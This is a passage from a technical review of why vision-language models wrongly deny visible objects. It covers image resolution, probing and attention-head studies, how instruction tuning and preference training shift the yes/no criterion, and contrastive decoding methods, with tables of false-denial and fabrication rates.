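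LLaVA-1.5, with $a = 0.31$ and $b = 0.22$, followed a clear picture 73% of the time. From that baseline, the formula gives about 53% after a blur that lowers $\tau$ to 1/17, about 59% if the expectation is three units stronger, and 37% with both changes. The model can therefore fail to report an object when the picture is blurred and the expectation against it is strong, even if it would usually report the object under either condition alone.

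This is the same kind of calculation as weighing unclear pixels against the odds of finding a train in an office. But the formula explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between items, so most of what determines a particular answer is still unknown.

The models' evidence for the unexpected object came mainly from the object itself. Blurring only the eagle weakened the model's preference for "eagle", while turning an area of the same size elsewhere grey did almost nothing. In a heavily blurred picture, restoring only the object raised the share of answers that followed the picture over expectations by 10 to 35 points in the nine models tested. But in a clear picture, sharpening the object or increasing its contrast didn't help, and cropping the picture to the object made most models do worse. Poor visibility therefore can't be the main reason why models answer from expectations when the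 picture is clear.

To find where the visual evidence reaches the answer, Vankadaru and DuTell ran each model on the original picture and replaced some of its internal vectors with those from a greyscale copy. In the early layers, this changed the answer only when they replaced vectors at the image tokens. In the late layers, it changed the answer mostly when they replaced vectors at the position where the model produces its answer. The switch came between 53% and 74% of the way through the network. It came at about the same depth when the picture matched the expectation, so these models don't seem to have a separate mechanism for rejecting surprising pictures.

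A few attention heads help move the evidence into the answer. The researchers selected 20 heads in each model and replaced their outputs with average values. In seven of the eight designs, this reversed 4% to 25% of the answers that had followed the picture, compared with at most 6.5% for random heads. Amplifying the selected heads corrected 12% to 33% of the answers that had followed the expectation. The picture had not changed, so in those cases the model must already have held usable evidence for the unexpected object. At least two thirds of the answers that had followed the expectation stayed wrong, perhaps because the evidence was weaker or because these heads don't carry it. On a second set of pictures, amplifying the selected heads worked better than amplifying random ones in only five of nine models.

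Choosing "parrot" when the picture shows an eagle is not quite the same as denying that there is an eagle, so Vankadaru and DuTell also gave three LLaVA models yes/no questions about ordinary photographs. Accuracy was 22 to 37 points lower when the photograph contradicted the answer the model gave without seeing it. But this default answer was mostly a habitual "yes" or "no" rather than an expectation about the object, and editing the object no longer mattered more than editing the rest of the picture. Shifting the models' internal vectors against their default answer raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 13.6 points when the photograph contradicted that answer but lowered it by 11.8 points when the two agreed, so the shift mostly exchanged one kind of error for another.

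### Detail that never reaches the language model

Some visual detail is lost before the image reaches the language model. Vankadaru and DuTell found that blurring a full-size picture hardly affected three of the models they tested. Those models first shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels a side, which discards most of the detail that the blur would have removed. When the researchers blurred the picture after shrinking it, the blur affected these three models as much as the others.

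Shrinking a photograph affects small objects most. If a photograph 640 pixels wide shrinks to 336, an object 24 pixels across becomes about 13 pixels across, slightly smaller than one 14-pixel patch. No change to attention heads or decoding can restore detail that the resized photograph doesn't contain. This loss of detail helps explain why models deny small objects more often than large ones on both POPE and ORIC-Bench.

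More pixels don't always help. *SemVink* (2025) tested models on optical illusions with hidden content and found that the models recognised the content only after the researchers shrank the picture. At high resolution, the models' attention went mostly to background detail. The coarse pattern was still in the pixels, so a model can miss something visible even when no resolution has been lost.

In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues studied three VLMs built on CLIP and found that the language model can make up for some weaknesses in the image tokens. A poor result from the encoder alone therefore doesn't prove that the full model lacked evidence of the feature.

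### The erased part as a mirror image

The same question arises about erased parts, which current models often report as visible. Either the models don't detect that a part is missing, or they detect it and still give the expected answer.

Luo and colleagues examined Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that makes this error more often than the nine in their main test. They used AUROC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, to measure how well different signals separated edited photographs from originals. A linear probe scored between 0.89 and 0.94 from the second layer onwards, while the model's immediate answer scored 0.82. The logit lens scored no higher than 0.64 until the last few layers, so until then whatever the probe detected was not in a form that favoured the words of the right answer.

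The probe may have learned to recognise edited pictures rather than missing parts, so its success may not show that the model holds evidence it doesn't use. A generative image editor had redrawn 64% of the edited photographs, which can leave traces across the whole picture. When Luo and colleagues trained probes on small areas of the picture, a probe trained far from the missing part did as well (0.734) as one trained where the part had been (0.727). They acknowledge that the probes may be detecting the edit itself.

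They also tried to improve the answers by telling the model to be a careful inspector and by steering it, which meant adding to its internal state a vector that pointed from original towards edited pictures. The steering results cover 179 pairs of photographs, and the prompt results cover all 452. The $d'$ values are calculated from the published percentages.

| Qwen3-VL-8B, answering after reasoning | "Not visible" when the part was erased | "Not visible" when the part was there | $d'$ |
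|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 29.4% | 2.9% | 1.35 |
| "Careful visual inspector" prompt | 45.6% | 7.5% | 1.33 |
| No steering | 27.9% | 2.8% | 1.33 |
| Moderate steering | 45.8% | 7.8% | 1.31 |
| Strong steering | 65.2% | 21.8% | 1.17 |

Strong steering raised the average accuracy on the two kinds of picture from 62.6% to 71.7%, which Luo and colleagues describe as recovering part of the gap between the probe and the answer. But the steering only made the model more likely to say "not visible", without making it better at telling the pictures apart, and its false denials rose from 2.8% to 21.8%. The steering therefore didn't help the model use the information that the probe had found.

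A separate small experiment in *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model* shows how much the form of the question can matter. LLaVA-1.5 said "yes" every time it was asked whether a picture contained a lamp, even for the 39 pictures without one. When the question offered a choice, such as a lamp or a dog, the model was right 77 times out of 78. The yes/no answers clearly didn't use everything the model had registered. But choosing "dog" only requires recognising the dog, so the result doesn't prove that the model had registered the lamp's absence.

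### Which explanation fits which denial?

When a model says a very small or badly blurred object is not there, the best explanation is that the model lacks the visual evidence. The image may not contain enough detail after resizing, and restoring detail to a blurred object changes many answers. For these objects, increasing the resolution is more promising than changing how the model chooses its answer.

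When a large, clear object appears in an unlikely setting, the model more plausibly has the visual evidence but gives more weight to its expectation that the object won't be there. Sharpening such objects doesn't help, but amplifying a few attention heads corrects some of the answers. GPT-5's denials of large objects on ORIC-Bench fit this pattern, but this explanation of them rests on analogy because nobody outside OpenAI can run these experiments inside GPT-5.

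If changing only the text makes a denial disappear, the model must have gotten at least some usable evidence from the picture. This applies to some of MedGemma-4B's "No consolidation" answers, since the model could often name the finding once the negated option was removed. It also applies to the video questions that models answered correctly after researchers deleted the models' earlier replies. These comparisons need no probe, and they are arguably better evidence than most of the internal measurements because they show that the model can use the information to answer.

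An ordinary denial, such as that of the spoon, is the hardest to classify and may not fit either explanation completely. A model can represent the spoon strongly enough for a probe to detect it and for attention to concentrate on it, but too weakly to meet a strict criterion for saying "yes". Nearly half of LLaVA-1.5's apparent denials on POPE may be of this kind, because they would disappear with a neutral criterion.

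## Which parts of training push a model towards "no"?

The same model can deny many visible objects or few, depending on what it practises after learning to match images with captions. The next stage is usually instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example questions and answers. Many models then go through preference training or reinforcement learning, which favour some of a model's possible replies over others. (The shortage of negations in captions matters mainly when a question or answer contains one.)

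### The mix of yes and no answers

Instruction tuning teaches a model how often the answer is yes, as well as what objects look like. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the presence questions in training have the answer yes. A model that fits this data well will say yes when

$$\frac{p(e \mid \text{present})}{p(e \mid \text{absent})} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

where $e$ is the evidence in the picture. If half the answers are yes, the evidence only has to favour the object slightly. If a third are yes, the evidence must be more than twice as likely with the object as without it.

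In signal detection terms, this makes the criterion $c = \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$, where $\pi$ is the share of "yes" answers in training. For a model with a $d'$ of 2, lowering $\pi$ from two thirds to one third moves $c$ from −0.35 to 0.35 and raises the false-denial rate from 9% to 26%, with no change in sensitivity.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) varied this mix in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*. Most models at the time had learned only from instructions that matched the image, which would explain why they said yes to almost everything. The researchers had GPT-4 write 400,000 instructions, some of which mentioned an absent object, a wrong attribute or a false fact. They trained a model on different proportions of matching and mismatched instructions and tested it on yes-or-no questions.

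When trained on two fitting instructions for every false one, the model wrongly rejected 5% of the fitting ones. This rose to 8% with equal numbers, 13% with twice as many false ones, and 90% when all the training instructions were false. The equal mix was a good compromise. Compared with the first mix, it lowered accuracy on fitting instructions by 3 points but raised accuracy on false ones from a little over half to more than 80%. Training on twice as many false instructions as fitting ones lowered accuracy on fitting instructions by another 5 points and raised accuracy on false ones by less than 10.

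This is good evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers changed the proportions directly. But the test questions came from the same collection as the training data, and the effect on other questions was weaker. One model trained on this collection, mPLUG-Owl, had 65% accuracy and an F1 of 73% on the adversarial version of POPE, which implies that it said yes to about 65% of the absent objects and said no to only about 5% of the present ones.

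Training only on questions about objects that are present pushes a model towards "yes". In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on about 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the positions, colours, numbers and parts of things in the picture. None of them asked for a yes or a no, but the model's share of "yes" answers on adversarial POPE still rose from 43.0% to 61.7%.

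Recall rose by 13.9 points and precision fell by 15.0, which implies that false denials fell from about 25% to 12% and fabrications rose from about 12% to 35%. Sensitivity fell from about 1.9 to 1.6, so the drop in denials did not come from the model getting better at telling present features from absent ones. The training method also taught the model to score the right answer above two similar wrong ones, but training on the right answers alone raised the yes ratio almost as much, to 58.8%.

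Training on equal numbers of present and absent objects doesn't guarantee a neutral criterion either. Qwen3-VL-8B became stricter about answering "yes" after training on such a mix from ORIC.

### Objects that usually appear together

A model also learns which objects tend to appear together, and this could lead it to answer "no" when asked about an object in an unusual place. But the most detailed study of this bias in training data mostly found the opposite error, where models answer "yes" about an object that is absent.

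Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, built a test called POPEv2 from 500 COCO photographs that the models had probably seen in training. They copied each photograph, covered one object in the copy with a black patch, and asked the models about that object in both versions. Each object took up 5% to 25% of the picture, so it was easy to see in the original.

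The 11 models denied between 4% and 15% of the uncovered objects. They claimed to see covered objects much more often than that, at rates from 6% for Qwen2-VL-2B to 51% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Some of those yes answers may be sensible guesses, because a black patch at the end of a leash suggests a dog behind it.

To find where the bias arises, Li, Zhou and colleagues trained linear probes on normal photographs and tested them on the edited ones. Probes on the language model's last layer were about 95% accurate, compared with about 81% for the model's own answers. The researchers conclude that the bias lies in the language modelling head, the final matrix that turns a vector into a score for each token. For a picture with a remote control, the head gave higher scores to absent objects that often accompany remotes, such as a TV.

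The gap shows that the last layer holds information the model doesn't use in its answers. It is weaker evidence that the head has learned false associations, because a probe sets its own threshold for each kind of object. Some of the gap could come from the model's looser criterion for saying yes.

Their remedy, Obliviate, retrains only this head, about 2% of the model. The model first describes its training images again, and a program picks out the phrases that mention invented objects. Training then makes those phrases less likely, while ordinary training on correct answers protects the model's other abilities. The false-denial rates below are calculated from the published yes ratios and the accuracy on the edited photographs.

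| Model | False denials before | False denials after | Fabrications before | Fabrications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4.6% | 18.0% | 51.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 5.4% | 15.0% | 35.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.8% | 7.8% | 22.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 11.6% | 7.8% | 5.8% | 8.4% |

False denials rose in six of the seven models trained with Obliviate, and almost quadrupled in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The exception, Qwen2-VL-2B, was the only model that had leaned towards "no" before the training. Obliviate seems to have moved the criterion towards neutral, whether a model had leaned towards "yes" or "no". It also improved sensitivity somewhat, from about 1.7 to 1.9 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

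There is controlled evidence that training against fabrications can increase denials. There is less evidence that co-occurrence contributes to them. The association that leads a model to report a TV in a picture with a remote may also lead it to deny a train in an office, but the researchers didn't change how often objects appeared together in training. The link to denial is an inference from the correlation between unusual scenes and missed objects.

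### Training against fabrication

Preference training usually starts with pairs of answers to the same question about an image. One answer, $y_w$, is preferred, for instance because it contains no invented objects, and the other, $y_l$, is rejected. The most common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p(y_w \mid v,x)}{p_0(y_w \mid v,x)} - \beta \log\frac{p(y_l \mid v,x)}{p_0(y_l \mid v,x)}\right)$$

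where $p$ comes from the model in training and $p_0$ from the model it started as. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

Suppose a picture shows a dog on a leash, the preferred caption is "a dog", and the rejected one is "a dog with a frisbee". The model can reduce the loss by getting better at noticing that there is no frisbee, or by naming fewer objects in general. This pair doesn't discourage the model from leaving out the leash.

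*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with four public versions of it that other groups had trained to reduce fabrication. The caption figures come from 500 COCO photographs. The POPE figures are for the random version of that test and are calculated from the published accuracies and yes ratios.

| Version | Visible objects named in captions | Share of named objects that were invented | False denials on POPE | Fabrications on POPE |
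|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.5% | 26.4% | 21.0% | 2.2% |
| RLAIF-V | 68.4% | 7.4% | 33.7% | 0.7% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 65.1% | 7.3% | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| CSR | 66.0% | 11.4% | 21.2% | 2.0% |
| HA-DPO | 76.2% | 21.5% | 25.2% | 1.6% |

All four versions named fewer visible objects, but their denials increased by different amounts. RLAIF-V made about 190 more apparent denials than the original on POPE's 1,500 questions about present objects. It also made about 20 fewer fabrications. CHAIR-DPO and CSR lost about 15 points of coverage in their captions but denied hardly any more objects when asked, so they must still have had usable evidence of many of the objects they left out. An increase in omissions therefore doesn't reliably predict an increase in denials.

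The extra denials came almost entirely from a stricter criterion for answering "yes". For each trained version, Lee added a constant to the original model's preference between "yes" and "no", chosen to make it answer "yes" as often as the trained version did. The adjusted model's accuracy was within 0.8 points of the trained version's, and the two gave the same answer to at least 94% of the questions.

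Lee made the original model end its captions sooner, until it named as many visible objects as each trained version. This reproduced 58% to 86% of the reduction in fabrication for RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR. But the trained versions hadn't simply learned to write shorter captions. RLAIF-V's captions were slightly longer than the original's (93 words against 90) but named 2.2 kinds of object instead of 3.2. Forcing the three versions to keep writing recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost coverage, because they mostly mentioned the same objects again.

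When the model ends its text can still matter at an earlier stage of training. *Less is More* (2024) reduced fabrication by about 23% by removing the fifth of the instruction data that most discouraged the model from ending its text. A lower fabrication rate alone doesn't show how many visible objects the model also stopped mentioning.

Other comparisons show that these methods often reduce coverage, but not always. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists AMBER results for eight such methods applied to LLaVA-1.5-7B, which covered 51.6% of the annotated objects beforehand. Four methods raised coverage slightly, to at most 53.2%, and four lowered it, to as little as 45.5%. The three methods with the least fabrication all lowered coverage, but another, mDPO, cut fabrication by over 40% and raised coverage to 52.4%. Small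 differences depend on the set-up, since HA-DPO gained half a point of coverage here but lost 2 points on the same benchmark in Lee's tests.

*VaPR* (2025) found that several models that had favoured "yes" on NaturalBench, a test with paired questions and paired images, gave "no" as a direct answer more often than "yes" after preference training. *VaPR* attributes the shift to better perception and reasoning, but a stricter criterion for saying "yes" would produce the same shift. POVID, another trained version of LLaVA-1.5-7B that Lee examined separately, moved towards "yes" instead. The direction therefore depends on the training pairs and the method, and comparisons between finished models can't show which of these was responsible.

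### Changing only the reward

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, come closer to isolating the cause. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning to describe photographs and compared several ways of rewarding it. When the reward only penalised invented objects in the reply as a whole, the share of invented objects fell to 4%, but coverage of the visible objects also fell sharply. Rewarding coverage as well increased it, but the share of invented objects rose to 17%.

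Giving a whole reply a single reward has two drawbacks. If a description mentions nine visible objects and an invented one, a low reward makes all ten mentions less likely. And if the answer key lists only some of the visible objects, the model gets no credit for mentioning the others. COCO's labels covered 2.7 objects per reply on average, so Long and colleagues made a fuller answer key that covered 5.1.

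They also scored each part of a sentence separately, penalizing invented objects, rewarding newly mentioned visible objects, and slightly penalizing parts with no objects. With this scheme, coverage rose from 50.5% to 69.6% while the share of invented objects fell from 11.8% to 9.4%. Models trained with three standard reinforcement-learning methods scored lower than the untrained model on a measure that combines the two, even though those methods used the same answer key. By a separate count, the untrained model stated 41.6 facts per detailed description, while models trained with two of these methods stated only 31.7 and 24.3.

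This is the best evidence that penalising fabrication can itself make a model describe less, and that a more precise reward can avoid this. It is weaker evidence about denial. Long and colleagues also tested the model on AMBER's yes/no questions. Their scores imply that it wrongly answered no to about 33% of the questions whose answer was yes. This rate fell to about 26%, but nearly all of the improvement came from letting the model write a description before answering, which helped the untrained model almost as much.

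### No points for "I can't tell"

Many reinforcement-learning set-ups give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. *HumblePRM* (2026), which trains VLMs to recognise ambiguous scenes, argues that this scoring tends to reward confident answers whether or not the image supports them. It credits Kalai and colleagues (2025) with showing that confident guesses usually outscore admissions of uncertainty.

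Suppose a picture shows what may be a spoon half hidden behind a bowl, and 40% of pictures like it contain a spoon. If a correct answer scores one point and a wrong answer or "I can't tell" scores nothing, "no" averages 0.6 points and "yes" averages 0.4. A model trained with this scoring learns to say no, so it denies the spoon in every such picture that has one. If 60% of the pictures had a spoon, the model would learn to say yes and would report a spoon in the 40% without one. The scoring explains why a model answers yes or no on weak evidence, but which one it chooses depends on which answer it has learned is more likely to be right.

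One fix is to give partial credit, $\lambda$, for admitting uncertainty. If $p$ is the probability that the object is there, a model then does better to abstain when

$$\max(p,\,1-p) < \lambda$$

For a yes/no question, the left side is never below one half, so a credit of 0.5 or less changes nothing. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the model should abstain whenever $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.7, as it is for the spoon. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a study of text-only models, warns that a model rewarded for abstaining may stop attempting difficult questions. A VLM could similarly learn to say "I can't tell" about every small object.

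When a model describes an image, it can avoid committing on an object by leaving it out. Suppose a correct mention earns one point, an invented one loses $k$ points, and an omission scores zero. Mentioning an object then raises the expected score only when the probability $p$ that it is present exceeds $k/(1+k)$. With $k = 4$, the model should leave out anything it is less than 80% sure of. The same doubt that makes it answer "no" in a yes/no test would then make it omit the object from a caption.

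The arithmetic is sound, but there is only indirect evidence that this kind of scoring causes false denials. *TRAPSBench* found that 16 VLMs rarely abstained when a video didn't settle the question, although probes of their internal states could often detect that it didn't. This would be expected if training had taught them to guess, but the test didn't vary the training. *VL-Calibration* (2026) proposes changing the reward to penalize errors more when the model's visual certainty is low. To reduce false denials, the penalty would have to apply to an unsupported "no" as much as to an unsupported "yes".

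### Refusals that turn into denials

Safety training could plausibly add to the problem if a model's refusals to identify people carried over to other questions. Li, Ling and colleagues' explanation of why Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered "no" every time remains untested. The training experiments on yes/no balance and fabrication didn't examine refusals.

Declining to name someone is different from denying that anyone is there, so the habit of declining would have to spread to questions about whether a person is present. If it did, we would expect denials to be most common for people. If a model also denies every chair and traffic light, either the habit has spread much further or the denials have another cause.

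## How does the way an answer is decoded change yes and no?

Training determines the scores a model gives to "Yes" and "No". A separate program turns those scores into an answer, and changing that program can change the answer without changing the model. If no other word is likely, only the difference between the two scores matters. With this difference, or margin, written as $m = s_{\text{yes}} - s_{\text{no}}$, the probability of "Yes" is

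$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

Suppose a picture shows a spoon and the model scores "Yes" 1.0 and "No" 1.4. The margin $m$ is −0.4, and the probability of "Yes" is about 40%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the higher score, answers "No" every time. Sampling, which picks at random according to the probabilities, answers "No" about 60% of the time. The program could instead add a constant $b$ to every margin and answer yes whenever $m + b$ is above zero. With $b = 0.5$, it would correctly answer yes for the spoon, but it would also answer yes for every absent object with a margin between −0.5 and 0.

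Sampling adds errors when the model is right and fairly sure. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) describe a picture without a mobile phone for which LLaVA-1.5 gives "Yes" a probability of 8.8% and "No" 91.2%. Greedy decoding always returns the correct "No" for this picture, while sampling returns "Yes" about once in eleven tries.

### Subtracting the scores for a degraded picture

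Contrastive decoding runs the model on the real picture $v$ and again on a degraded version $v'$, then combines the two scores for each word $w$:

$$s_{\text{new}}(w) = (1+a)\,s(w \mid v) - a\,s(w \mid v')$$

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, added random noise to the picture. They reasoned that a model relies on its expectations when the picture is hard to make out, so subtracting its scores for the noisy picture from its scores for the original should remove those expectations from the answer. In their example of a black banana, more noise made "black" less likely and "yellow" and "green" more likely.

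With yes/no questions, the rule can have a different effect. The scores below are invented, and $a$ is 1:

| Object | Real picture (yes, no) | Degraded picture (yes, no) | Combined (yes, no) | Change in answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 1.0, 1.4 | 0.2, 1.6 | 1.8, 1.2 | false denial becomes correct yes |
| Absent | 1.0, 1.3 | 0.3, 1.5 | 1.7, 1.1 | correct no becomes fabrication |

The rule adds $a(m - m')$ to the margin, where $m'$ is the margin for the degraded picture. This adds 1.0 for the present object and 0.9 for the absent one, so adding a constant would have had nearly the same effect. The rule works as intended only if the degraded picture makes the model expect the absent object. If the degraded picture's scores for that object were 1.4 for "Yes" and 1.2 for "No", the combined scores would be 0.6 and 1.4, and the answer would correctly stay "No".

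For questions about presence, noise seems mostly to hide objects. When Yin and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 only the noisy pictures from POPE's random version, its yes ratio fell from 39.2% to 28.2%. As the noise in a picture of fruit increased, the model's count of uncut fruits fell from four to three, then two, then none. Subtracting scores that lean towards "No" pushes the answer towards "Yes".

### The 2023 results and their baseline

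Leng and colleagues tested three models on POPE. These counts for the random version follow from their published precision and recall:

| Model | False denials before | False denials after | Fabrications before | Fabrications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 408 | 251 | 93 | 117 |
| Qwen-VL | 408 | 271 | 50 | 70 |
| InstructBLIP | 312 | 310 | 267 | 154 |

Recall rose by about 10 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 9 for Qwen-VL. InstructBLIP's recall hardly changed, but its precision rose from 81.67% to 88.55%. For LLaVA-1.5, $d'$ also rose, from 2.1 to 2.4, so the method seemed to do more than move the criterion.

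But the baseline used plain sampling, whereas the new method also included a "plausibility constraint", which discards every word that is less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. In the phone example, the constraint removes the error even without a degraded picture, because the 8.8% probability of "Yes" is just under a tenth of 91.2%.

Yin and colleagues tested the parts separately. The last three columns are calculated from their accuracies and yes ratios for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the random version:

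| Decoding | Accuracy | Yes ratio | False denials | Fabrications | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.6% | 39.8% | 26.6% | 6.2% | 2.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint | 85.4% | 39.8% | 24.8% | 4.4% | 2.4 |
| Sampling with the constraint and contrast | 87.8% | 46.4% | 15.8% | 8.6% | 2.4 |
| Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 23.7% | 2.1% | 2.7 |
| Greedy with contrast | 88.6% | 46.4% | 15.0% | 7.8% | 2.5 |
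| Greedy, with close calls changed to "Yes" | 89.6% | 44.2% | 16.2% | 4.6% | 2.7 |

The constraint alone produced the whole rise in $d'$. Adding the contrast prevented many denials but caused more fabrications, and it didn't make the model any better at telling present objects from absent ones. With greedy decoding, $d'$ fell. The rule in the last row answers yes whenever the two probabilities are close. It needs no second picture, and it prevented almost as many denials as the contrast did while causing fewer fabrications.

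On the adversarial version, adding contrast to greedy decoding lowered the false-denial rate from 24% to 15% but raised the fabrication rate from 9% to 21%. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 81.9%.

Contrastive decoding reduced false denials in these tests, but so did much simpler methods. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the question lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's false-denial rate from about 25% to 14% on the random version, and raised its fabrication rate from 2% to between 5% and 6%.

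Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested whether contrastive decoding does anything that a constant shift couldn't. On 9,000 POPE questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 85.49% of the time with greedy decoding and 85.04% with contrastive decoding. When they replaced each question's shift with the average shift, 1.23, accuracy rose to 86.48%. The best constant, 0.84, gave 86.86%, although they chose it using the same questions. So the variation in the shift between questions, which is the only part that could reflect what a picture shows, made the answers less accurate overall.

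They also found that the contrast pushed fabrications towards "Yes" almost as strongly as it pushed correct "Yes" answers (3.32 versus 3.60). That comparison leaves out all "No" answers, and therefore all false denials. The published averages imply a mean shift of about −0.4 for "No" answers, so the contrast doesn't shift every answer by the same constant. The experiment with constants is more relevant to false denial because it covers every question.

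### Telling a better decoder from a moved threshold

The fairest comparison is between two decoders with the same yes ratio. On a balanced test, the more accurate of the two then produces fewer false denials and fewer fabrications.

To compare the new decoder with the plain model, a researcher can run the plain model with greedy decoding and add a constant to its margins until it outputs yes as often as the new decoder does. The researcher chooses the constant without using the correct answers, so it can't favour the plain model by fitting them. Lee used much the same method to study preference training.

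Comparing $d'$ is quicker but less reliable, because it assumes equal spread, which may not hold. The close-calls rule changes little except the threshold, yet on the adversarial version it lowered $d'$ from about 2.1 to 2.0, a difference too small to show that one decoder is better.

### Newer decoders

Some newer versions reduce both kinds of error. Shin (2026), in *BTS*, removed the picture from the second run instead of adding noise. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,400 adversarial questions, about half of them about present objects:

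| Decoding | False denials | Fabrications | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 253 | 141 | 85 ms |
| Contrast with a noisy picture | 243 | 220 | 156 ms |
| Contrast with no picture | 247 | 125 | 110 ms |

Contrast with no picture improved the answers, since both false denials and fabrications fell, but it prevented only 6 of 253 false denials and took 29% longer. On LLaVA-NeXT, the same method changed 69 answers across the three versions of POPE, all from "No" to "Yes". False denials fell from 95 to about 80 in each version, while fabrications rose by between 4 and 13.

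The plausibility constraint may explain why so many denials remain. If "Yes" has less than a tenth of the probability of "No", the program discards "Yes" however strong the contrast is. Shin suggests this explanation but didn't record the probabilities needed to test it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, report that AvisC raised recall from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered the fabrication rate from 8.1% to 7.0%. AvisC makes its degraded version by using attention to guide changes to the image's internal representation. The model said yes about as often with AvisC as with the baseline (41.5% and 41.2%), so the improvement doesn't come from a change in the threshold for saying yes. It might still come from a weak baseline, because plain greedy decoding in Bendre and colleagues' experiment did better than AvisC on both measures, with 76.7% recall and a 5.7% fabrication rate, although the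 set-ups may differ.

In Chen and colleagues' main test, the model picks which of five objects is in the picture instead of answering yes or no. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 71.1% without contrast, 69.2% with contrast against a noisy picture, and 83.1% with AvisC. This is the best evidence that some kinds of contrast help a model identify what is present. Part of the gain may have a simpler cause. The program sampled the answers, and contrast can make random mistakes rarer by widening the gap between the model's scores for possible answers.

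*CHASD* (Huang, Zhang and Luo, 2026) describes a method that adds noise only to the image regions that receive the most attention, and only when every word has a probability below one half. On AMBER, the original contrastive decoding lowered LLaVA-1.5's recall from 68.1% to 55.6%. This drop means more wrong yes answers, not more denials, because AMBER measures recall on questions whose correct answer is no.

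The published scores imply that the original method cut false denials from about 27% to 8% but raised wrong yes answers from 32% to 44%. *CHASD* lowered both error rates, to about 19% and 26%. The second difficulty is again the baseline. Averaged over three collections of photographs, *CHASD* scored 88.6%, 84.7% and 80.6% on the random, popular and adversarial versions of POPE. Yin and colleagues got about the same with plain greedy decoding (88.4%, 85.0% and 81.1%), whereas Huang and colleagues report only 81.2%, 76.8% and 73.0% for their baseline.

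The baseline can determine whether contrast appears to add or remove denials. Yin and colleagues found that contrast with a noisy picture raised LLaVA-1.5's recall from 76% to 85% on the random version. Jo, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, found that it lowered recall from 89% to 85%. Both found 85% recall with contrast, but their results for the unmodified model differed, perhaps because of the prompt.

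Jo and colleagues' own method, which applies the contrast inside the attention layers, made false denials more common in LLaVA-1.5 but less common in Qwen-VL. On the adversarial version, LLaVA-1.5's false-denial rate rose from 11% to 20%, while its fabrication rate fell from 31% to 13%. Qwen-VL's false-denial rate fell from 26% to 16%, while its fabrication rate rose from 6% to 17%.

Results for somewhat newer models also vary. The counts below are calculated from scores in *Revisit What You See* (2025) for POPE's random version, which has 1,500 questions of each kind. SID is a contrastive method whose degraded version keeps only the image tokens that received little attention.

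| Model | Decoding | False denials | Fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Greedy | 475 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Contrast with a noisy picture | 454 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SID | 381 | 11 |
| InternVL3-8B | Greedy | 126 | 38 |
| InternVL3-8B | Contrast with a noisy picture | 148 | 62 |
| InternVL3-8B | SID | 147 | 64 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a very strict criterion for saying yes, so SID could remove 94 apparent denials while adding 8 fabrications. That may be a good trade even if a constant shift toward yes would achieve the same result, though some of those denials are probably labelling mistakes. For InternVL3-8B, both methods increased both denials and fabrications.

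Other methods need the same comparison. *SDCD* (2026) reports a recall gain of about 7.5 points, to 72.07%, and describes this as correcting "over-refusal". Liu, Deng and Zach (2025), in *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation*, choose which layer of the model to take the answer from, which requires only one run. Their method raised accuracy over greedy decoding by 4.82 points on average and brought the yes ratio 8.81 points closer to one half. Where the original model says yes too often, a more balanced ratio means more "No" answers, some of which could be false denials.

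Changing how a caption is decoded can make a model invent fewer objects but also leave out more of the visible ones. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Enhancement*, adjusted how Qwen3.5-9B draws on the picture, the prompt and its own earlier text. With greedy decoding, the adjustment lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 47.4% to 40.0%, but it also lowered the share of visible objects mentioned from 74.1% to 67.1%.

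### Cropping, locating and detecting

Cropping can keep the detail that a model discards when it shrinks a whole photograph. If the user crops a region 160 pixels wide and the model enlarges it to 336, an object 24 pixels across grows to about 50 and covers the area of 13 patches instead of less than one.

Given the mixed results that Sun and colleagues and Vankadaru and DuTell got from cropping, it seems most promising for small objects.

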